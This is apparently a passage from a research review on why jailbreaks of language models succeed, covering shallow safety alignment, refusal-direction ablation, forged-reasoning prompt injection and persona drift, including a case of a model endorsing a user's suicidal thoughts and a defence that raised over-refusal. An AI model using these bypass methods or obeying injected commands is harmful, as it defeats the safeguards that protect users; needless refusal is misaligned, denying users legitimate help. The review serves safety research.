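The prefilling result is the least surprising, because the model was trained on almost exactly that situation. The suffix and sampling results are more informative about a shared cause, since neither attack appeared in the training. But all three attacks work by getting past the opening, so they are a narrow sample of the attack families. Suffixes also succeeded nearly one time in five, even though the search targeted only an agreeable opening. An adaptive attack could target a longer stretch of harmful text, and the researchers accept that such attacks might succeed. Fine-tuning on harmful data still worked on the repaired model, though often less well.

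In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of recovery training could come from any extra safety training. They gave one copy of Llama 2 more practice at ordinary refusals and another copy practice at recovering, using the same harmful requests. Prefilling 50 harmful tokens succeeded 80.4% of the time against the first copy and 9.0% against the second. For prefilling, the benefit therefore comes from learning to recover, but they did not run this comparison for suffixes.

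### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues' other repair leaves the safety behaviour where it is and makes the opening harder to change. It multiplies the training signal for each token by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model during fine-tuning, π<sub>aligned</sub> is the same model before fine-tuning, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the formula for a probe. At the start the two models agree, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, its weight shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the weight on its training signal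 is about 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for the rest. The model then learns the first token about half as strongly and the next four hardly at all, but it learns later ones nearly as before.

With this restriction, fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. When the data taught the model to see itself as totally obedient, the rates were 8.1% and 79.5%. The restriction usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly. The conversation-summary score was 50.1 instead of 51.7, but the drop was larger on school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

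This is good evidence that much of these models' safety behaviour depends on the opening of the answer, because restraining mainly the first five tokens preserved most of it. The defence suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public, since an attacker can train without the restriction.

### Why training would stop early

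Qi and colleagues suggest that nothing in standard safety training teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for training don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

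Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue the text it has begun. Their theorem assumes that the base model eventually becomes almost certain of the next token in a refusal or a harmful answer. More precisely, it assumes that for any small number ε, there is a position *t<sub>c</sub>* after which the model gives that token a probability above 1 − ε.

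The proof first considers how a model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits barely alters the result. Training can affect the probabilities only by changing the logits. If *C* is an upper limit on how sensitive the logits are to the model's internal numbers θ, then for positions after *t<sub>c</sub>*

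$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\right\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

The left side measures how much a small change in θ affects the predictions at that position. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2*C*. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the training signal, which comes mainly from early tokens that the model doesn't yet predict well. The argument applies both to training a model to imitate refusals and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer.

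The last step extends the argument from one update to many. Each update can make the late predictions slightly less certain, which means a slightly larger ε. If the updates are small enough, ε stays small throughout, and the trained model's late predictions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. In that case, safety training has mainly changed the start of the answer.

The theorem's conditions limit what it explains. The permitted size of each update shrinks as the number of updates grows. This caps the total change to the model, so the proof doesn't cover longer or more forceful training. The assumption of near-certainty is also too strong for real text. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language, where many wordings would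 do. With ε = 0.5, the square root in the formula equals 1, and the limit is no tighter than one that holds for any prediction. They therefore present the measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

Even in that weaker form, the idea helps explain why recovery training works. The base model assigns low probability to a refusal in the middle of harmful instructions, so training on one produces a strong signal late in the answer.

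### When harm begins in the middle

An answer that begins with a refusal can still turn harmful, so the opening words don't fully determine whether the rest is safe. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short harmful passage and had the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 and on Gemma 2, a later model from Google.

Recovery training gave only partial protection. Inserted passages of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded against 18.4% to 34.3% of requests, while prefilled passages of the same lengths succeeded against 3.8% to 20.9%. Llama 2 was then trained on insertions, each placed at whichever of 32 random positions made the model most likely to continue the harm. This cut the success rate of insertions to between 2.7% and 5.9%, while prefilling succeeded about as often as it had after recovery training. On Gemma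 2, however, prefilling worked better against the model trained on insertions than against the one trained to recover.

These results count against the narrow claim that the first few words of an answer decide the outcome. They fit a broader claim that a model tends to continue whatever the most recent text has started, and that the opening is the easiest place for an attacker to exploit this. As with prefilling, the attacker here has to write part of the model's answer, which most chatbot users can't do.

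Training on insertions also made attacks that work through the prompt less successful. On 200 requests, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and the rates for two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. The rewriting attacks rarely succeeded even before this training, so their rates could not fall much. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the insertions, because there was no copy of the model trained on ordinary refusals for comparison.

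### Continuation and refusal inside the model

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They gave Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 pairs of prompts with identical words. In one version, a phrase inviting the model to continue was inside the user's message. In the other, it came just after the message, where the model treats it as the start of its own answer. The second version produced many more harmful answers.

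The researchers copied the activation of one head at a time from one version to the other and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Only a few heads had a large effect. The researchers then switched off each of these heads individually, calling it a safety head if harmful answers became more common and a continuation head if they became rarer.

Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. Against Llama 2, the attack normally succeeded 16.0% of the time on one set of requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this rate to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds when the model's tendency to continue the text outweighs its safety training. This explanation is close to the idea of competing objectives.

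The researchers' names for the heads go somewhat beyond the evidence. Removing a "continuation head" makes harmful answers rarer, but the researchers did not check whether these heads also help the model continue harmless text. They also cut answers off after 32 tokens, so the results don't show whether the same heads matter later. Strengthening the safety heads while counteracting the continuation heads lowered the success rate on a second set of requests from 26% to 11% for Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% for Qwen2.5. Using randomly chosen heads as a control lowered it only to 24% and 30%, which makes the result more convincing.

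The safety heads also seem to have different functions in the two models. When Deng and colleagues asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful, switching off safety heads in Llama 2 reduced its detection rate from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5 the rate stayed at 97.1%, which suggests that its safety heads produce refusals but do not help it recognise harm. The same attack can therefore face different defences in different models. The study did not test suffixes, role-play or long conversations.

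### Making safety training deeper

Changing the order of ordinary training examples can also deepen safety behaviour, without the unnatural examples that recovery training adds. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions whose safeguards had been removed. Each example paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. They ranked the pairs by difficulty, treating a pair as easy if the model's own answer before this training already resembled the safe one. They then trained in three stages from easy to hard, measuring progress at each new stage against the model from the previous one.

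To measure depth, they took unsafe answers and calculated how much less likely training had made each token:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. These values are natural logarithms, so 3.3 means a token is about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means it is about 8,000 times less likely. Even standard DPO therefore affected tokens well beyond the opening, so shallowness is a matter of degree.

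After staged training, the success rate of prefilling fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Alibaba's Qwen3 and from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to the added depth, but their experiment can't isolate that effect. Staged training also made the models safer in general, reducing harmful answers to requests with no jailbreak from 23.5% to 9.9% on average. A model can also learn to avoid particular unsafe wordings without learning to refuse, since it could express the same content in other words.

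### Moving the decision to an assessment

A different approach still lets a short passage determine the rest of the answer, but has the model use that passage to decide explicitly whether to comply. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' *SHALLOWDEFEND* (2026), the model begins every turn by writing a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a label, comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version of the training, the reward depends on whether the final label is correct, which the researchers know because they built each practice conversation from a harmful or a harmless request.

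On attacks spread over several turns, the method raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. Asking the models for the assessment and label without any training gave 66.3% and 71.8%. When people wrote the attacks, only 58.5% of the trained Llama 3.1's replies were safe. The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On one test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

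Ma and colleagues report that the divergence caused by training now spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This is hard to interpret because they scored every model on an ordinary reply that contained no assessment or label. The positions they report are only where those parts would normally appear.

Their experiments with the label are more convincing. When the researchers inserted a refusal label, even the untrained models gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations. When they inserted a compliance label, the untrained models' safety fell sharply, while the trained models stayed much safer. So training had affected the reply as well as the label.

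The protection after the label was still limited. When the researchers prefilled the answer with a refusal label and the start of a harmful reply, safety declined as that start grew longer. On Qwen3, the trained model eventually did little better than the untrained one. The method is meant to defend against attackers who control only the user's messages, and the tests replayed prepared conversations that did not adapt to the defence.

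### Attacks that depth may not explain

If a model doesn't detect that a request is harmful, nothing would trigger a refusal, either at the start of its answer or later. This could happen when an attacker encodes the request or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. Recovery training would then help only if the model detected the harm while writing its answer, which is a separate ability.

Ma and colleagues apply the shallow-alignment explanation to long conversations. They argue that by the last turn, the conversation has made it seem natural for the answer to open with compliance. Removing the label from their method did far more damage than removing the assessment, which suggests that committing to a decision matters more than describing the user's intent. But all their training used conversations with hidden harmful aims, so the models may also have become better at recognising such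 aims.

These experiments also covered a narrow range of models. Most used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots, and several used Llama 2, released in 2023. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that the work of Qi and colleagues does not show that all safety-trained models share a single shallow structure, or that early tokens explain every jailbreak.

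A strong effect at the start doesn't mean that all safety behaviour is superficial. Before any repair, Llama 2 failed to produce an answer with the highest harm score in 43% of cases, even when the answer already began with 40 harmful tokens. Some of those answers may just have been poor, since its base model also fell short of that score on 31% of plain requests. The figures are consistent with some safety behaviour beyond the opening, but they don't show how much.

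## The view that attacks suppress one internal signal

If a model refuses only when one internal signal is strong enough, any prompt that weakens the signal enough should succeed, whatever it looks like. A role-play scene, a cipher and a string of gibberish could all work for the same reason. On this view, the weakness lies in the activations the model computes before it writes its first word. When the model opens its reply by complying, that is only a result of the weakness.

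The idea comes from experiments on the refusal direction by Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 openly available chat models from five families, ranging in size from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### The two-way experiment

Arditi and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, at the tokens just after the request. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, left out of the averages, to choose among the resulting candidate directions. They looked for one that changed little besides refusal.

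When they then removed the part of each activation that lay along the chosen direction, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models refused those too. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The removal results show that these models need the direction to refuse, and the addition results show that it can make them refuse harmless requests. The models still worked after the removal. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because those topics are close to those that models refuse.

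A jailbreaker changes only the prompt, so the researchers also checked whether a prompt could have the same effect. They took one optimised suffix that worked on the smallest model and ran 128 harmful requests alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strong both in the plain requests and in those with the random suffix. The working suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. With that suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended less to the harmful request and more to the suffix. The random suffix rules out added length as the explanation, but this part of the study covers only one suffix on one small model.

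### From a control to a cause

These results support a common cause because they suggest that every refusal depends on one signal. If so, a successful attack must either weaken that signal or block its usual effect. Protecting the signal might then protect against many families of attack at once, which is the aim of adversarial training on the refusal feature.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives further evidence that the bottleneck is narrow. In four open models, activations at the token where the model commits to a reply varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at tokens in the text itself in the three models with reported values. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed a moral judgement score by only 0.02. The model could still tell right from wrong,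 but it no longer declined requests because they were harmful.

A signal that can control refusal need not be the one that every attack acts on. Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, and their suffix experiment found one attack that suppresses it. Other attacks might leave the direction intact and prevent refusal by interfering somewhere else in the model.

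Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, produced a failure of this kind by steering. They computed a direction for a compliant persona, which in Llama 3.1 had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction. Adding the persona direction reduced the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. Also adding the refusal direction at an early layer raised the rate to only 2.6%, but adding it at two late layers raised it to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the persona stops it from reaching the answer.

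Zhong and Li's experiment has several weaknesses. Over half of the steered outputs were incoherent, and 42.2% were actual bypasses. A small negative cosine can also matter when the added vector is long, so the steering may still have directly weakened the refusal signal somewhat. Removing the persona direction restored refusals to 96.8%, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which just undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later is more informative, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction there. Even so, they tested steering, and a prompt that asks for a compliant persona may work differently.

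### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

It is also unclear whether the original direction tracks harmfulness or the decision to refuse, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, all without jailbreaks.

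They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. They then checked which ordinary group each mismatched group resembled.

| Requests | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

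Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Averaging activations at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, respectively. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

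The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that a refusal direction would favour. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal. If so, the unchanged "No" doesn't show that the model's judgement stayed the same.

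The refusal signal fell overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of attack. A detector built on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of successful persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. In these cases the model answered even though its harm signal should have led it to refuse.

In Llama 3.1, *HARC* finds that the harm and refusal directions are most alike around the twelfth of 32 layers and diverge in the late ones, so a study's choice of layer affects how distinct they look. Not all attacks leave the harm signal intact, either. The same paper reports a rewording attack that lowered it while the refusal direction stayed active.

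This view survives in a narrower form, in which some attacks may share a failure to turn recognition of harm into refusal. Other attacks prevent the recognition itself, so strengthening the link between recognition and refusal would not stop them.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured that link for role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and sent both with and without the role-play. Let *r* be the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations without it, and δ the same difference with it. Their score is, in essence,

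$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means all of the original difference remains along *r*, and 0 means none of it does. For example, if *r* is (3, 4) and role-play changes the difference to (3, 3), the score is 21/25, or 0.84. If role-play changes it to (1, 0), the score is 3/25, or 0.12.

Across two sets of requests, three model families and four role-play designs, the difference stayed strong at the request and weakened at the markers where the answer begins. We would expect any successful attack to weaken it somewhat at those markers, so its strength at the request is more informative. It shows that these attacks did not work by hiding the harm. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected internal changes caused by the role-play, the models began refusing again. They chose the settings for these tests on one group of requests and evaluated them on others.

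*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a similar division among attention heads. Attack text suppresses one group in the early layers, while another group in the middle layers stays active.

Even when a model still recognises that a request is harmful, its refusal may depend on only part of that recognition. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests and measured how much its refusals and moral judgements changed. Swapping more of the moral content changed the judgements increasingly, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. An attack on such a model would need to suppress only that direction, even if the model could still judge the request to be wrong. Llama 3.1's refusals appeared to use broader moral content, so the signal an attack must suppress may differ between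 models.

### Cones and independent directions

The other main revision concerns how many refusal directions there are. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a search program to find directions that control refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues had used averages. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. Removing the new directions reduced the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 40% less than removing the standard one did.

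The search found whole regions of such directions, which the researchers call concept cones. A cone starts from several directions at right angles to one another, *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b<sub>N</sub>*, and contains every mixture of them with weights that are zero or positive:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With two starting directions, the cone is the wedge between them. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.6, 0.8) lies in the cone and (0.6, −0.8) does not. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. The region counts as a refusal cone only if the directions throughout it control refusal.

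Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though more slowly in larger Qwen models.

A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two switches on different walls can control the same lamp, and two directions at right angles can feed the same computation in a later layer. The researchers saw this happen: when they removed one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker further on. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions *p* and *q* meet it if removing either one leaves the other as strongly expressed as before, at every layer *l*:

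$$\cos(a_l, p) = \cos(a_l^{-q}, p) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(a_l, q) = \cos(a_l^{-p}, q)$$

Here *a<sub>l</sub>* is the normal activation and *a<sub>l</sub>*<sup>−*q*</sup> is the activation after the removal of *q*.

The search found several directions that approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal, though later ones tended to have weaker effects. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing more of them at once produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the standard direction. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce this increase. This is evidence that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal.

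It is less clear whether ordinary jailbreaks use these different directions, since a search program can find directions that a model rarely uses on its own. To test whether prompts could reach one of the independent directions, the researchers optimised suffixes to suppress it, and these succeeded 36% of the time. A prompt can therefore act on that direction when designed to, but ordinary jailbreaks may not. The researchers also trained all their directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated using the standard refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

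If the independent directions do correspond to separate mechanisms, the common-cause claim can still hold, but for a small group of signals rather than one. Two attacks could then succeed by suppressing different signals, and a defence that protected only one signal would not stop an attack that suppressed another.

The number of directions also depends on which refusals researchers include. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks information or an ability. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made three models refuse nearly everything, which Joad and colleagues describe as turning a single control knob. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because differences between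 the directions' effects are hard to detect when a model refuses nearly everything.

Joad and colleagues' removal tests are more useful. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal ended 87.1% of refusals of harmful requests in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma 2 and 69.5% in Llama 3. Removing the direction computed from a general set of safety refusals ended only 12.5%, 1.8% and 14.1% on the same test. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a large part, which a narrow set of examples can miss. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. Some features appeared across many kinds of refusal, and others belonged to particular topics or styles.

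*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single direction, layer or attention head that accounts for refusal in Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A probe that used the whole activation predicted refusal better than the best single direction, by 0.06 to 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This only partly conflicts with the earlier results, since a direction can control a behaviour without carrying all the information about it. But the paper's attempts to steer the models with a single direction also failed. Where the direction is measured may matter, since the paper searched for one in the first four tokens of the answer, while Arditi and colleagues took theirs from tokens before the answer began.

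### Reasoning models and larger models

In a reasoning model, a decision to refuse can exist in the written steps as well as in the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how much each contributes. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered it away from refusal under different conditions:

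| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering failed on most requests, probably because the text still contained reasons to refuse. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, nearly all the refusals disappeared. After the steering stopped, the new reasoning still led the model to comply with about half the requests.

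Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and written reasoning jointly maintain refusal. The comparison between 39% and 70% does not quite show that the reasoning resists steering, because some of the increase could come from removing the reasoning alone, and the study reports no test of removal without steering. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, since only the text changed.

These results weaken the idea of a single signal at a single moment, but a single direction can still strongly influence the model if it acts during reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the two-way test works in Qwen3-14B, another reasoning model, which gave harmful answers to 91% of requests after the direction was removed. Attackers can also target the written reasoning steps. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that the model's own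 reasoning could lead it to refuse or keep it from refusing.

The findings may also depend on model size. Arditi and colleagues included models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, and *HARC* also reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions at that scale. The search for cones covered models only up to 14 billion parameters, and the evidence on the role of written reasoning comes mainly from one model of 8 billion. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on the leading commercial chatbots because they have no access to the activations.

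## The view that the model misjudges who is speaking or which character it plays

Before safety training, a language model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, including someone willing to help with a crime. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training leaves this ability in place and mainly refines one character, the Assistant. When a user asks a question, the model predicts what the Assistant would say. If refusing harmful requests is a trait of the Assistant, a jailbreak could work by getting the model to write as a different character.

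A model can also misjudge where the text it reads came from. A chatbot should follow its user's instructions, ignore orders on a web page, and rely on its own earlier reasoning. To do this, it has to work out the source of each passage, so an attacker who disguises the source can give a passage authority it shouldn't have.

### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

A model receives a whole conversation as one continuous text. The chatbot's software inserts role tags, which mark each passage as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's reasoning, its reply, or material from a tool such as a web browser. In a prompt injection, text from a less trusted source gains the authority of a more trusted one. Typically, an AI agent reads a web page and obeys an instruction hidden there. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that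 these attacks work because models infer a passage's source mainly from its writing style.

To test the idea, they needed a probe for the role that a model internally assigns to each token. Ordinary conversations make poor training data because tags and style always go together. Reasoning has reasoning tags and also reads like someone thinking aloud, so a probe could learn either cue. Ye and colleagues instead took neutral text from the web and placed identical copies inside each of the five kinds of tag. Only the tags differed between copies, so the probe could learn only how tags change the activations. For a token *t* with activation *h<sub>t</sub>*, its output for the reasoning role is

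$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

The name comes from "chain of thought", another term for written reasoning. The researchers define "Userness" and "Toolness" in the same way.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in GPT-OSS-20B and changed only the tags:

| Tags | Average CoTness of the reasoning passages |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
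| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text scored 3% and the model's replies 5%. When user tags surrounded everything, the reasoning passages had a Userness of only 2%. The researchers also tested four models on user messages from 200 real conversations, placed inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

Because the probe had learned from tags alone, these results show that style and tags move activations along the same direction, and that style has the larger effect. They don't show that the model no longer represents the tags, because a linear probe measures only part of the activations and the rest may still encode the true source.

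### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues built an attack to exploit this confusion. It adds a fake version of the model's own reasoning to a harmful request, and this reasoning concludes that answering is acceptable. They tested the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, although the figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's reports. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Its success rate was 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models and over 80% on the others.

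Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument mattered little. Style mattered much more, as success fell from 61% to 10% when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style of reasoning. The forgeries' average CoTness, as measured by the probe, fell from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had therefore scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%.

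Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. These attempts mixed original and reworded forgeries, so other effects of the rewording could explain part of the trend. An experiment on AI agents avoids this problem. The researchers hid the same command in web pages using 212 different framings, some of which simply claimed that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 2% where the command had the lowest Userness and 70% where it had the highest.

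Most of this evidence concerns text that impersonates a more trusted source. Ye and colleagues study only jailbreaks that do this, for example by imitating the developer's instructions or faking earlier replies in which the model complied. They suspect that many other attacks exploit the same flaw, but leave the question open.

Leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like their own reasoning, but still don't identify its source correctly. If so, developers have blocked this attack without correcting the error that made it possible.

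### Whether role confusion causes the attacks

A probe can predict an attack's success without measuring what causes it. Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, repeated parts of the study on GPT-OSS-20B and tried to change the role signal directly in tests with 16 harmful requests. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on the attacks' success. But steering along a direction designed to control compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak.

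Mogford then replaced the activations of forged passages with those of the reworded versions. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. Two other observations suggest that the role signal might be a by-product. About 95% of the difference between the two versions lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and CoTness no longer predicted success among passages of the same style. Mogford considers the question unresolved.

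In reply, one of the original authors agreed that the probe's direction is probably not the one that controls behaviour. The author bases the causal argument on the agent experiment, where the command stayed the same and only the framing changed. Compliance can't have caused the Userness score, because the researchers measured the score before the model answered. A hidden third factor would have to respond to both real tags and false claims about the source, and also cause compliance. The author argues that any such factor would be the role itself or part of it.

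The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a broad meaning of "role". A signal that marks text as an order to follow would meet all these conditions. A framing might strengthen that signal without making the model misjudge who wrote the text.

### Finding the Assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They kept answers that another model judged to be in character, and averaged the activations to get a vector for each character. They also averaged the activations from the model's answers as itself. The axis is the difference between the model's default and the average character:

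$$v = a_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for character *i*, and the sum covers the *n* characters that the model fully adopted. The questions were mostly requests for advice and opinions, so the axis does not come from comparing refusals with harmful answers.

The researchers got a similar result when they searched for the line along which the characters differed most, without labeling which one was the Assistant. In all three models, this line had fantastical characters at one end and characters like reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default Assistant close to the reviewers and consultants. Adding the axis to models that had only been pretrained made them describe themselves more often as having supportive jobs. The Assistant therefore seems to build on human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

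Lu and colleagues next tested 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful persona with a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, which suggests that the axis is not just the refusal direction.

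### Drift during a conversation

A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 eventually endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

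The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. Long conversations may therefore work by leading to messages that would shift the model anyway, rather than by building up pressure with each turn. The shift can also reverse. Qwen 3 moved away from the Assistant when told to play a broker of inside information, then moved back after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

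To see whether position predicts harm, the researchers had the model play many different characters and then asked it a harmful question. Models further from the Assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the Assistant.

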